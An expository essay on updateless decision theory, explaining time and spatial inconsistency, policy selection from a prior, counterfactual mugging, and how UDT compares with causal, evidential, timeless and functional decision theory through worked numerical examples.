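# Updateless Decision Theory and Consistent Choice Across Time and Space

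## Choices that conflict across time and across places

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent works out the best response to every possible observation, judged by the probabilities it held before observing anything, and then keeps to that rule whatever it observes. Wei Dai proposed it in an online post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, partly as a guess at the content of timeless decision theory (TDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky had been slow to publish. The two theories have much the same motive. The UDT entry on LessWrong, the forum where Dai's proposal took shape, traces UDT to one defect in older theories, whose agents can want one thing in advance and another when the moment comes.

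This defect also occurs outside thought experiments. A person resolves to save money and then spends it. Two offices of one firm each put half of a shared budget into a different project, when either project needed the whole budget. In both cases, one agent makes decisions at different times or places, and those decisions undermine each other by the agent's own standards.

### Some terms

A decision point is an occasion on which an agent acts, specified by its time, its place and the information available there. The agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before observing anything. The utility of an outcome is a number for how good the agent considers it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents expected utility as the traditional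 way to evaluate options.

In an invented example, a farmer must decide whether to cover the hay in her field. Her prior probability of rain is 0.3. Covering the hay costs 10, while leaving it uncovered costs 30 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. Without further evidence she should leave it uncovered, because the expected cost is only 9. But she owns a barometer, which falls before 80 per cent of wet days and 20 per cent of dry ones. When she sees it fall, she updates, meaning that she replaces her prior with probabilities conditional on what she has observed and uses those to choose. The probability of rain is now 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63, so covering the hay has the lower expected cost. If the barometer holds steady, the probability drops to about 0.10 and she leaves the hay uncovered.

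She could also have decided before looking. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might have, and with two observations and two actions she has four policies to compare. Under the prior, the expected cost is 10 for always covering, 9 for never covering, 5.6 for covering only after a fall, and 13.4 for covering only after a steady reading. The best policy prescribes the same act for each reading as updating does, so she acts the same way whether she plans ahead or waits. Updateless choice means following the policy that is best by the prior, whatever the observation. It is a distinct doctrine only where the two methods recommend different acts.

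The statistician Leonard Savage used two proverbs to explain when an agent can plan everything beforehand, as Ken Binmore recounts in *Making decisions in large worlds*. "Look before you leap" suits a small world, where an agent can always think ahead. In a large world, the agent cannot cross some bridges until it comes to them.

The definition of expected utility leaves open how the probability of an outcome should depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that causal decision theory takes this dependence to be causal, so an agent considers what each act would bring about. Anything the act cannot influence has the same probability for every act. In evidential decision theory, an agent uses the probability of each outcome conditional on the act, so an act can gain value by being a sign of something good that it does not cause. Followers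 of either theory usually apply it to one decision at a time, using their current, updated probabilities. UDT departs from both theories on this point.

### A reversal over time

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Strotz (1955) asked whether a person who chooses the best consumption plan today will follow it later, if he is free to reconsider and everything has happened as he expected. Strotz deliberately left out risk, so that new information could not explain a change of mind. He concluded that the person generally will not follow the plan. This is time inconsistency, in which an agent later rejects a plan that was best by its earlier preferences.

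Hyperbolic discounting produces the effect. An agent that discounts this way values a reward of amount A, due after a delay D, at A/(1 + kD), where k sets how steeply value falls with delay. With k = 1 per day, $100 now is worth 100 and $150 tomorrow is worth 150/2 = 75, so the agent takes the $100. Ten days earlier, the $100 was worth 100/11, about 9.1, and the $150, then eleven days off, was worth 150/12 = 12.5, so the agent planned to wait for the $150.

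| The agent judges on | $100 due on day 10 | $150 due on day 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 9.1 | 12.5 |
| Day 9 | 50 | 50 |
| Day 10 | 100 | 75 |

Before day 9 the agent prefers to wait, on day 9 it is indifferent, and after day 9 it prefers the smaller sum. The rewards and their dates have not changed, and the agent has learned only that time has passed, as it knew it would. Strotz described more generally, without using this formula, a discount function that overvalues near satisfactions relative to distant ones. The psychologist Ainslie counts scores of experiments that report the hyperbolic pattern.

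Exponential discounting avoids the reversal. Each day of delay multiplies value by the same factor d, so a reward of A dollars delayed by D days is worth A times d to the power D. Because the $150 always comes one day after the $100, it is worth 1.5d times as much on every date up to day 10, and the agent's ranking of the two never changes. If d is one half, the agent prefers the $100 both on day 0 (about 0.098 against 0.073) and on day 10 (100 against 75). If d is above two thirds, it prefers the $150 on every date. Strotz illustrates this by saying that the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 must be the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

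Strotz proved that, in his model, exponential discounting is both sufficient and necessary to keep every plan intact. Summaries of the result tend to omit that this requirement applies only to discounting by distance from the present, which Strotz separated from weighting by calendar date. Someone may care more about champagne on 26 September because the day is near, or because it is a birthday. The weight due to the birthday does not change as the day approaches, so weights of this kind can take any form without disrupting plans.

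Some apparent reversals of preference are not real. Schwarz's blog post *Time consistency and stationarity* describes someone who likes an occasional glass of wine, had none yesterday, and wants one today. She does not want one in ten days, because she knows she will have had wine the day before. When day 10 comes, she still does not want it. Her preference between wine and no wine differs from day to day, but her preference about any given day stays the same over time.

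A hyperbolic discounter who doesn't foresee the reversal plans to wait and then takes the $100; Strotz called such people spendthrifts. One who does foresee it may precommit. On day 0 he would pay up to about $3.40, the difference between 12.5 and 9.1, to put the $100 out of his own reach. Strotz himself had his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant forgoing interest. Alternatively, the discounter can use consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those his later self will carry out. Strotz thought that people precommit less than one would expect because uncertainty makes it valuable to keep options open. A policy in the sense above partly addresses this concern because it can prescribe different acts for different observations, but only for contingencies the agent has thought of.

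### The same reversal over distance

The same kind of conflict can arise across places when discounting depends on kilometres instead of days. In an invented example, an agent has two branches on a straight road and can support one of two projects. Project A is worth 100 and is at kilometre 0, and project B is worth 150 and is at kilometre 1. Each branch discounts a project by its distance from the branch, using the same formula with k = 1 per kilometre. The near branch, at kilometre 0, values A at 100 and B at 75. The far branch, ten kilometres from A and eleven from B, values A at 9.1 and B at 12.5. The near branch therefore prefers A and the far branch prefers B, even though both use the same formula.

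Suppose also that a project goes ahead only if both branches fund it, and that each branch can fund only one. If each follows its own ranking, the near branch funds A, the far branch funds B, and neither project is built. Each branch would have preferred the other's project to nothing. This is an example of spatial inconsistency, in which parts or copies of one agent at different places make choices whose combined result none of them would have chosen for the whole.

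Exponential discounting is less effective at removing conflicts across places than across time. It reconciles these two branches, which lie on the same side of both projects. But suppose a third branch is at kilometre 1, beside B, and value halves with every kilometre. That branch values B at 150 and A at 50, while the branch beside A values A at 100 and B at 75, so each prefers the project beside it. This conflict can arise because moving along a road can bring one project closer and take the other further away, whereas waiting a day brings two future rewards closer by the same amount.

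### Where the conflicts come from

The examples of discounting over time and over distance both arise from indexical values, which are preferences that refer to "me", "here" or "now", so what they favor changes with the decision point. Both branches could sincerely agree that "nearer projects matter more" and still disagree about which projects matter more, because different projects are nearer to each branch. A commenter on Wei Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) draws the same parallel, treating both hyperbolic discounting and selfishness among coexisting copies as disagreements over values between copies of one agent. The copies exist at different times in the first case and in different places in the second.

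Conflict can also arise when values stay fixed but new information comes in. In LessWrong's example, Alice announces that she will hunt Bob down if he steals from her, and Bob can tell whether she means it. Suppose, to add some numbers, that she loses 20 from a theft and another 30 from carrying out the threat. If she would carry it out, Bob steals with probability 0.01, and her expected loss is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. If she would not, he certainly steals, and she loses 20. Beforehand, the better policy is to retaliate. But once Alice learns that Bob has stolen, the 20 is gone whatever she does, and by her updated probabilities retaliating would only lose her another 30. Counterfactual mugging, the standard example in the literature on UDT, involves the same kind of regret about a plan after bad news.

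The farmer also received news, but she still wanted to follow her plan, because what she does after one barometer reading does not affect how she fares after the other. Alice's readiness to retaliate, by contrast, affects how likely a theft is, so it benefits her mainly in the cases where no theft occurs. After a theft, she has ruled those cases out and gives them no weight.

The hyperbolic formula can arise from uncertainty as well as from impatience. Consider an agent that has no impatience but fears that whoever owes the money will go bankrupt, at a constant daily rate that the agent does not know. If its prior over that rate is an exponential distribution with mean 1 per day, the probability that the debtor is still solvent after D days is exactly 1/(1 + D). On day 0 this agent values the two sums at 9.1 and 12.5, just as the impatient one does. On day 10 it observes that the debtor is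 still solvent, which is evidence of a low rate. The chance that the debtor lasts one more day is now 11/12, so the $150 is worth 137.5 and the agent waits as planned. The impatient agent reverses its choice because it restarts its discounting from each new present day, which an agent that merely updates does not do.

The remaining source of conflict is a payoff shared by several decision points, which can cause conflict even without indexical values or new information. Suppose the two branches no longer discount, so both value A at 100 and B at 150. Each project still needs both branches, and they cannot communicate. If each expects the other to fund A, each does best to fund A, and the agent gets 100 when it could have had 150.

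The same thing happens within a single life. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* treats an agent's successive selves as players in a game. In its example, Dean wants to get a lot of work done, and he stays up late working because he doubts that tomorrow's Dean would make use of an early night. In the essay's formal model, all the selves share one reward function and each correctly predicts its successors. They can still remain in a worse pattern than another available to them, because each expects later selves to punish any departure from it. The essay argues that a lack of trust is enough to cause this, even without a preference reversal.

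### From which standpoint?

In each of these cases, the same act can be judged from at least two standpoints. The self on day 0 and the self on day 10 disagree about the $150, the near and far branches disagree about project B, and Alice before the theft disagrees with Alice after it. Strotz treated the choice of standpoint as a question of consumer sovereignty, the principle that people should get what they themselves choose. He asked at which date the chooser is sovereign, and decided that the principle has no meaning here because "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". He compared the agent to a family of brothers in which the eldest divides the income of an estate each year and then dies, leaving the next to divide it by his own weights. It is also disputed whether reason requires the brothers, or the selves, to agree at all.

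The updateless answer is to judge every choice from the prior, as part of one policy for all the decision points. Given a single prior and a single utility function, this deals with two of the three sources. Alice retaliates, because the policy of retaliating costs 0.5 and the alternative costs 20. The two branches fund B, because a policy for both of them is compared as a whole and they no longer have to guess at each other. (That they can each find the same policy without talking is an assumption here, and not a small one.)

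Wei Dai writes that UDT "solves" the problem of indexical values only by assuming them away, through the kind of utility function it uses. That function assigns a number to a whole course of events described from no particular position. Such a description can include "$100 arrives on day 10" but not "I get $100 now". The function can still give day 10 more weight than day 11, or one copy of the agent more weight than another, as long as the weights don't change with the agent's position.

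The hyperbolic discounter has to fix his weights before he can choose a policy. Under his day 0 weights the best policy is to wait for the $150, and under his day 10 weights it is to take the $100. Both policies are consistent, and the method gives no reason to prefer one. Likewise, a policy for the two branches could use the near branch's weights, the far branch's, or some average of them. The commenter on Dai's post expects rational copies to negotiate common values. Perhaps they would, but the result would depend on their bargaining positions, and a day 0 self that can bind its successor has little reason to bargain. Strotz's practical suggestion was to trust people's judgment between dates when none of the dates is close, since the Smith of 1955 can weigh the Smith of 1960 against the Smith of 1970 about as well as anyone can. That would favour day 0 over day 10, but it is a judgment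 about which of Smith's preferences deserve respect, and he would have to make it before any policy could be best.

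## Choosing one policy before any observation

An agent with one prior and one utility function still needs a way to choose an act from an observation. Wei Dai described one in 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, and revised it in 2010. The original, which Dai now calls UDT1, compares possible acts for one observation at a time, while the revision, UDT1.1, compares whole policies. UDT1 shows more plainly how an agent can use an observation without updating on it.

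### The agent as a program

Dai puts the reader in the position of a decision algorithm, a program S that can read its own source code. Its input X is a string of bits containing all its memories and sensory data, and its output Y is its decision. S cannot find the right output by working out what S would return, because what S should be is still undecided.

So for each possible Y, S computes what would follow if it returned Y on input X. Any program that calls S with input X would receive Y and continue from there. Dai also counts programs that never call S but contain different code whose outputs match S's. This is logical dependence, a link between results that come from the same or related computations, with no signal passing between them.

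Dai treats the physical universe as a program too, one that runs S somewhere inside it. The agent has preferences about how such programs run. Because the agent may not know which program its universe is, Dai gives it a list of candidates, P1, P2, P3 and so on, and a utility function over combined histories ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩, where each Ei is a complete run of Pi. If the agent's preferences about one world don't depend on what happens in another, the utility function reduces to a utility for each run and a weight for each program, with the weights serving as the prior.

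When X arrives, S looks for the places where the world-programs call it with that input. For each Y, it forms a probability distribution over the combined histories, then returns the Y with the highest expected utility. Forming that distribution is much of the difficulty, because S cannot always deduce how a program would run given a hypothetical output. Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition" subroutine that supplies the probabilities. He leaves open how it would work and how to translate human preferences about the world into preferences about programs.

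### What the agent does with the observation

A Bayesian agent that sees X gives probability zero to every world in which it would not have seen X. It then renormalises, scaling up the remaining probabilities until they sum to one. Dai's program, S, instead keeps every world-program at its original weight and uses the input to identify which call it is answering.

Usually this makes no difference to the decision. For example, the farmer who sees her barometer fall had a prior probability of 0.24 for a fall followed by rain and 0.14 for a fall followed by dry weather. Covering the hay costs 10 in both cases, which adds 3.8 to her expected cost. Leaving it uncovered costs 30 if it rains, which adds 7.2. She would leave the hay uncovered if the barometer held steady, and those worlds add 1.8 to both totals, so she compares 5.6 with 9.0 and covers the hay. A farmer who updates drops the steady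 worlds and divides the rest by 0.38. She compares 10 with about 18.9 and also covers the hay. Subtracting the same amount from both totals and dividing both by the same positive number cannot change which is smaller.

S may therefore ignore a world-program that never calls it with X, provided that the program's run doesn't depend on what S would return for X. This saves effort without treating the world as impossible. If the run does depend on that output, S has to keep the program in the sum, even though S never receives X in that run.

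### From single answers to a whole policy

The exact statement of both versions is due to McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, a three-page note from 2011. For UDT1, he writes the mathematical intuition as a function M(X, Y, E). It gives the probability that the world-programs would run as the combined history E describes if the algorithm returned Y on receiving X. The algorithm computes, for each Y,

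EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) U(E),

with the sum taken over all combined histories E, and returns the output that scores highest.

Dai had assumed that the best answer to each input, worked out separately, would add up to the best policy. A game between two copies of one agent showed him that it need not. UDT1.1 therefore evaluates the policy directly. Let f be a policy, and let M(f, E) be the probability of the combined history E if the algorithm were to implement f. The algorithm computes

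EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E)

for every f under consideration, and calls the highest-scoring one f*. On receiving X it returns f*(X).

The observation enters only in that last step, where the agent looks up its act. As McAllister points out, an agent that remembers f* never has to compute another expected utility. The discussion in *UDT1.01*, a later attempt to turn the theory into a practical algorithm, describes the role of evidence in a phrase: "Observations are for locating yourself". The farmer's best policy still tells her to look at the barometer. (With k possible outputs and m possible inputs there are k to the power m policies, so comparing them all soon becomes hopeless.)

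### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's post *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case in which the two methods give different answers. Omega, an honest being that can predict people's decisions, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin and asks you for $100 because of how the coin landed. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay in your current situation. You will never meet Omega again, and your answer will have no other effects.

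In Nesov's version, Omega asks for the money on tails. Dai reverses the coin and writes the case as a short program that starts with a balance of $100. In the heads run, the program calls S with the input "heads" and deducts $100 if S pays. In the tails run, it calls a routine that predicts what S would return for "heads", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is that S would pay. If utility equals the final balance and the prediction is always right, the two policies compare as follows.

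| Policy on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| Refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The paying policy is better by 4,950, the same figure Nesov reaches by counting gains and losses without a starting balance. An agent that has updated on heads gives the tails run no weight, so it compares 0 with 100 and refuses to pay. Dai's agent also receives the input "heads", but it must still include the tails run in its sum, because the prediction in that run depends on the answer it is about to give.

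Paying can be the better policy even if Omega is not a perfect predictor. Suppose Omega predicts payment with probability q if the agent would pay, and with probability r if the agent would refuse. The paying policy is then worth 50 + 5,000q, and the refusing policy 100 + 5,000r. Paying is better whenever q exceeds r by more than 0.01, so at these stakes Omega only has to predict slightly better than by guessing.

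According to LessWrong's *Counterfactual mugging*, an agent following causal or evidential decision theory refuses to pay once the coin has landed, and the answer under timeless decision theory seems undefined. Yudkowsky has argued for paying if Omega makes the offer repeatedly, because paying now improves the chances of getting $10,000 in the next round. But a causal decision theorist could pay for that reason too, so the repeated case doesn't distinguish the theories, and Nesov's version excludes it.

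### When the best policy reproduces updating

In Dai's second example, his procedure produces ordinary Bayesian predictions. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, S receives the colours drawn so far and returns a probability p that the next ball will be red. It scores log₂ p if the ball is red and log₂(1 − p) if it is white, so a confident mistake lowers the score sharply. S has to maximise its average total score over all 10! orders in which the balls could be drawn.

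In three eighths of the orders that begin "red, red", the next ball is red. The value p that S returns for the input "red, red" affects its score only in orders that begin this way, where its average contribution is (3/8) log₂ p + (5/8) log₂(1 − p). This is highest at p = 3/8. The same reasoning applies to every other input, so the best policy is to return the number of red balls remaining divided by the number of balls remaining. A Bayesian who conditioned on the draws would give the same probabilities, but S finds them by looking for the function with the best average score, without conditioning on anything. Dai remarks that S could even approximate the function by brute force, generating random rules and keeping those that score well.

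In the sample run that Dai prints, the balls come out red, red, white, white, red, red, red, and then three whites. The predictions are 0.5, 0.44, 0.375, 0.43, 0.5, 0.4, 0.25, and then zero three times, for a total score of about −7.98. The order of the balls doesn't affect this score. There are 252 equally likely colour sequences, and the probabilities that this policy gives to the successive colours always multiply to 1/252, so it always scores −log₂ 252. A policy of always answering one half would score −10.

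The urn has two features that make this work. How often S receives a given input does not depend on its policy, and the answer it gives to one input has no effect on its score elsewhere. Expected utility then splits into separate terms, one for each observation x:

EU(f) = Σ P(x) V(x, f(x)),

where P(x) is the prior probability of observing x and V(x, y) is the expected utility of doing y, given x. Choosing the best act for each x after updating maximises each term, and so it maximises the whole sum.

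Counterfactual mugging fails the condition because the payoff after tails depends on what the policy prescribes after heads. Alice's threat against Bob fails it because her policy affects how likely she is to observe a theft.

### Policies that an updating agent cannot follow

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an agent that selects a policy can always behave like one that conditions on its observations, but not vice versa. An updating agent's behaviour amounts to a function from observations to acts. That function is one of those that UDT1.1 compares, so f* does at least as well. The converse fails in counterfactual mugging, where an agent that conditions on heads will not prefer 0 to 100, however carefully it reasons.

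They conclude that policy selection outperforms conditioning wherever the two disagree. This is true if policies are judged by the prior, but whether to judge them that way is the point in dispute. The argument also assumes that the world responds only to what the agent would do. If Omega paid $10,000 to anyone who reasoned by updating, whatever they then chose, two agents with the same policy could fare differently, and M would have to depend on more than f.

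Blackmail is a more practical example. In one of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, an extortionist can deploy a computer virus that will cost an automated stock trader $150 million unless the trader pays $100 million. The extortionist can predict the trader's behaviour and would also suffer from the virus, so it deploys the virus only when confident of payment. Once the virus is deployed, a trader that follows causal decision theory pays to avoid the larger loss. If its policy had been to refuse, it would have lost nothing, because the extortionist would not have deployed the virus.

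*UDT1.01* describes a different letter, to which evidential reasoning is vulnerable. Your house has a 1 per cent chance of termites, which would cost $10,000. Omega writes to you if exactly one of two things is true: you have termites, or you will send it $100 on receiving the letter. After the letter arrives, an evidential reasoner pays, because paying would be a sign of having no termites. By the prior, however, the policy of paying costs $199 on average ($99 in payments and $100 in termite damage), while the policy of refusing costs only the $100 in damage. The policy of paying has no effect on whether you have termites and only ensures that the letter comes in the 99 per cent of cases where you have none.

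An agent can choose policies without being updateless. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, also have their agents plan by choosing policies. In one of their two versions of evidential decision theory, the agent treats its entire future policy as evidence about what it will observe next. But it still conditions on its history so far, so it evaluates the rest of its policy from its current position. The paper achieves time consistency by computing values recursively, so that the agent correctly anticipates its own later choices. This is close to what Strotz called consistent planning. Such an agent could foresee that it would refuse Omega, and then refuse without ever having changed its mind. UDT1.1 also requires the choice to agree with the prior.

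### Precommitment and resolute choice

An updating agent can get the benefit of a policy if it acts early enough. Nesov describes a contract under which you owe a third party $1,000 if Omega asks you for $100 and you refuse. When Omega asks, refusing costs $1,000 and paying costs $100, so you pay without any unusual decision theory. This is called precommitment: the agent changes its later incentives, or removes some of its later options, while it still favours the plan.

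When an agent must commit to paying depends on its decision theory. In LessWrong's version, Omega makes its prediction by scanning the agent and running a simulation. Before the scan, a causal decision theorist commits to paying because it expects its commitment to affect the simulation. After the scan, it refuses to commit, even if it hasn't yet learned how the coin landed, because it can no longer influence the simulation. An evidential decision theorist will still commit then, since it takes its own decision as evidence of what the simulation does, but it too refuses once it has seen the unlucky result. Even after seeing that result, either agent can have a reason to pay if it thinks it might be the simulation.

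Soares and Fallenstein show that a causal agent able to rewrite its own code would adopt a rule that does well in problems of this type that begin after the rewriting, but badly in those that began before. In a variant of the virus case, the extortionist already has a copy of the trader's original code, and the trader can still modify itself before the extortionist decides. The trader reasons that nothing it does now can affect what the extortionist reads in the old code. If it is sure that the extortionist will predict payment and deploy the virus, it concludes that becoming a trader that refuses would turn a loss of $100 million into a loss of $150 million. It would therefore pay up to $49 million to avoid the modification. Selecting a policy by its causal effects alone has the same weakness, so Soares and Fallenstein hold that UDT also needs its second component, the treatment of logical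 dependence.

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed a way to keep to plans without contracts or rewriting. He contrasted two kinds of agent that foresee their own changes of preference. A sophisticated chooser follows Strotz's consistent planning, considering only plans its later self will carry out. A resolute chooser adopts the plan it judges best and then carries it out because it adopted it.

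McClennen objects that sophisticated choice wastes money. In *The feasibility of resolute choice*, a chapter of his *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), an entrepreneur offers to act as the sophisticated chooser's agent for a modest fee. The chooser accepts, although it would do better, however events turned out, by carrying out the plan itself and not paying the fee. The hyperbolic discounter is in a similar position on day 0, when he pays $3.40 to put the $100 out of reach. A resolute discounter would wait for the $150 without paying the $3.40, if he can. Defenders of sophisticated choice will reply that he may well be unable to, because on day 10 he prefers the $100.

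Resolute choice and updateless choice both require an agent to follow a plan that it would reject if it considered its options afresh, but they address different problems. *Connections*, the next chapter of McClennen's book, presents resolute choice as a solution for agents whose way of evaluating options departs from expected utility. Dai's agent maximises expected utility throughout, but it still faces a difficulty because its payoff in one situation depends on what it would do in another.

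### When no moment for committing occurred

Nesov designed his case to rule out precommitment. You first hear of the game when Omega tells you how the coin landed, so you could not have signed a contract beforehand, and a resolute chooser has no earlier plan to honour.

A policy does not need such a date. Nothing in the definition of EU(f) refers to the current observation, so an agent that works out f* only after hearing from Omega reaches the same result as one that worked it out years before. "Before any observation" describes the probabilities that the agent uses, and the calculation itself can come at any time. LessWrong says that a UDT agent behaves as if it had made every commitment it would have wished to make, without having to think of each in advance. A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* offers another picture: imagine that the program's creator had enough time to write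 a table giving the best output for every possible input, then find the entry for X and return it. (One could extend resolute choice to the plans an agent would have adopted had it considered them, and then little would separate the two doctrines in a case like Nesov's.)

Others recommended choosing among whole policies before Dai did. Soares and Fallenstein trace the idea to David Gauthier in 1994 and to Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne in 2004, who applied it to a decision problem with infinitely many steps. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne also defended standard decision theory against such problems. They argued that if a decision rule leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves, that does not count against the rule. On this view, the agent that refuses Omega is rational but unlucky to have had no chance to commit.

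Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this excuse has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and that we should abandon it. The excuse is hard to apply to an agent like Dai's S. A person may be unable to bind herself because her later self will want something else and act on it. S has no such later self to restrain and only chooses which function to compute, so saying that it "cannot bind itself" seems to mean only that it does not choose by policy.

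Paying still does not feel like a success, and Nesov ends by asking whether giving up $100 for a benefit that exists only in a counterfactual counts as winning. He rules out two easy reasons to say yes. The deal is unique, so paying does not improve the agent's reputation. The coin also lands the same way in nearly all branches of a many-worlds physics, so hardly any of the agent's counterparts receive the $10,000. According to LessWrong, Nesov observed that the slogan "rationalists should win" can be read as advice to refuse.

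A symmetric variant removes luck from the comparison. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays you $10,000 if you would also have paid after the other result. An agent that would pay in both cases is certain to gain $9,900, while one that would refuse in both gains nothing. An agent that considers only the result it has seen, and treats its answer as unconnected to what it would have done after the other result, always refuses and always does worse. Anyone who holds that the unobserved result can never matter to a rational choice has to accept that outcome. It does not follow that one should pay in Nesov's original case, where the person asked to pay gets nothing back.

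Following a policy can also lead to something much worse than losing $100. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes a case in which you face two boxes and can see a live bomb in the left one. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because it expected you to take the right box. If it had expected you to take the left box, it would have left that box empty. Functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, recommends taking the left box despite the bomb. If taking the right box carries even a small fee, the policy of taking the left is better by the prior, because it avoids the fee almost every time and is fatal only when the predictor errs. The person looking at the bomb is in that rare case, and she can agree with every step of the calculation and still ask why an average over cases she knows she isn't in should govern her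 choice.

### Which prior the policy uses

The answer to Omega also depends on two probabilities of one half, and *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* examines where they come from. They are not the agent's probabilities when it decides, because by then it knows the result. They are also not quite the probabilities it held before observing anything, when it had never heard of Omega. The usual calculation takes Omega's account of the game as given and treats only the coin's result as unknown. *UDT1.01* raises the more general objection that UDT1.1 uses an enormous amount of information about its environment, all of it included in the problem description from the start without any explanation of where it came from.

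The prior from which an agent chooses its policy can reverse the answer. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invents a second being, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega and nothing to anyone who would have paid. Let g be the prior probability of meeting Omega and n the prior probability of meeting No-mega. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950g on average, and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000n. The agent should pay only if n is less than about half of g, however small both are. Another commenter guesses in passing that the two beings are about equally likely to exist. If so, an agent that chooses from its original prior should keep its $100, even after meeting Omega. To recover the usual answer, it has to update on having met Omega but not on the coin, or have some reason in its prior to think No-mega is less likely than Omega.

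## How one choice can settle several actions

To compare policies, an agent has to work out what would be different if its policy were different. In counterfactual mugging, Omega's prediction would be different, even though the agent can't cause it to change. Timeless decision theory represents this kind of logical dependence in the same diagram as ordinary causes.

### Two calculators

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) describes two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both about to multiply 678 by 987 at the same moment. The two events are spacelike separated, meaning that they are too far apart in space and too close in time for a signal to pass between them. You have inspected both machines down to the transistors, but you haven't worked out the product. You learn that it is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you give each a probability of one half.

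You would also give a probability of one half to both screens showing 669,186, and almost zero to the screens disagreeing. A standard causal graph, which has a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects, cannot express this. In such a graph, if neither of two variables affects the other and you know everything that feeds into both, learning one tells you nothing more about the other. You already know the full initial state of both machines, so the screens are independent in the graph, and the probability that Mongolia shows 669,186 while Neptune shows 669,168 is one quarter. A ticket paying $100 in that event would then be worth $25, but Yudkowsky observes that you would not pay ten cents for it.

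Even if you know exactly what went into both calculators, you can still learn about one screen from the other. This is because of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what a computation will output that comes from limited thinking rather than missing observations. Two sealed envelopes with the same contents are different, because if you knew exactly what went into both, opening one would teach you nothing about the other.

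Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the product itself, with an arrow to each screen. He claims only that uncertainty about a computation works in our reasoning like uncertainty about a common cause, and he warns against reading the arrows as arithmetic physically acting on matter.

### The decision as a node

He then treats the agent's decision the same way and applies the result to Newcomb's problem. The agent can take both box A and box B, or only box B. Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only box B, and is empty otherwise. A causal decision theorist takes both, because the contents are already fixed and box A adds $1,000 either way.

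In Yudkowsky's version the agent is Andy, a person running as software. The experimenters copy Andy at 7 a.m., watch what the copy chooses, and fill box B accordingly. Andy chooses at 8. Bob, an onlooker, can predict what box B contains from Andy's choice, even though Bob is a causal decision theorist. On his own turn, Bob switches to a graph in which his choice has no connection with the box, and takes both boxes. Yudkowsky asks why Bob thinks he is a special case, when the graph he used for Andy has given correct predictions in a thousand games.

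The alternative is to choose as if setting the output of the computation, wherever that computation runs. Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) gives the rule as a formula. The agent picks the act A that maximises

Σ U(O) · P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe),

where the sum runs over outcomes O and U is utility. The boxed arrow stands for a supposition: set the output node to A, follow the arrows out of it, and see how probable O becomes. For Andy, changing this node changes his own act and the copy's act together, and so the contents of box B. He takes only box B.

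Unlike an updateless agent, this agent still uses what it has learned, as the words "rest of universe" indicate. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* describes one exception, which applies when the agent already knows some consequence of its own output. The agent then recomputes what that consequence would have been under a different output.

Parfit's hitchhiker is an example of the exception. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver who detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy will rescue her only if she will pay $1,000 once they reach the city. If she follows causal or evidential decision theory, she will refuse to pay when she arrives. The driver can predict this and leaves her behind. A timeless agent in the city knows that she has been rescued, but because the rescue depended on her output, she recomputes whether it would have happened under each choice. Had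 she been going to refuse, she would probably still be in the desert, so she pays.

In counterfactual mugging, the coin's result is not a consequence of anything the agent outputs, so the agent holds it fixed. The case in which Omega pays then has probability zero, and the agent refuses to pay. Timeless decision theory's formula yields this refusal if the coin counts as part of the rest of the universe. LessWrong's claim that the theory gives no defined answer here is fair insofar as the theory's early statements leave some of the conditioning unspecified. In his 2009 post, Yudkowsky concedes that problems remain and says that Nesov and Dai may have solved one of them with their updateless theory.

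### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, keep the node and change the treatment of observations. Their agent asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. Its rule is

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax_a E[ V | do( FDT(P, G, x) = a ) ].

Here P is the agent's probability distribution, G is a graph of logical and causal links, x is what the agent has observed, and V is the utility of the outcome. E is the expected value, and argmax_a picks the act a that makes it largest. The operator "do", from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets a node to a value, recalculates everything downstream, and leaves the rest unchanged. The function can appear inside its own definition because a program can contain a description of itself.

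The corresponding rule for causal decision theory is argmax_a E[ V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x ]. The causal agent varies a physical act rather than the output of a function, and it conditions on having observed x. The functional agent uses x only to select which output to vary, which also distinguishes functional from timeless decision theory. When asked for $100 after heads, the functional agent sets the node for its output on "heads" but still gives heads and tails equal probability. It therefore compares the same averages as Dai's agent, 5,050 for paying and 100 for refusing, and pays.

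| Theory | What the agent varies | What it does with an observation | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Its physical act | Updates on it | Refuses |
| Timeless, as first stated | The output of its computation | Updates on it, but recomputes effects of its own output | Refuses |
| Functional | Its output for this observation | Selects which output to vary | Pays |
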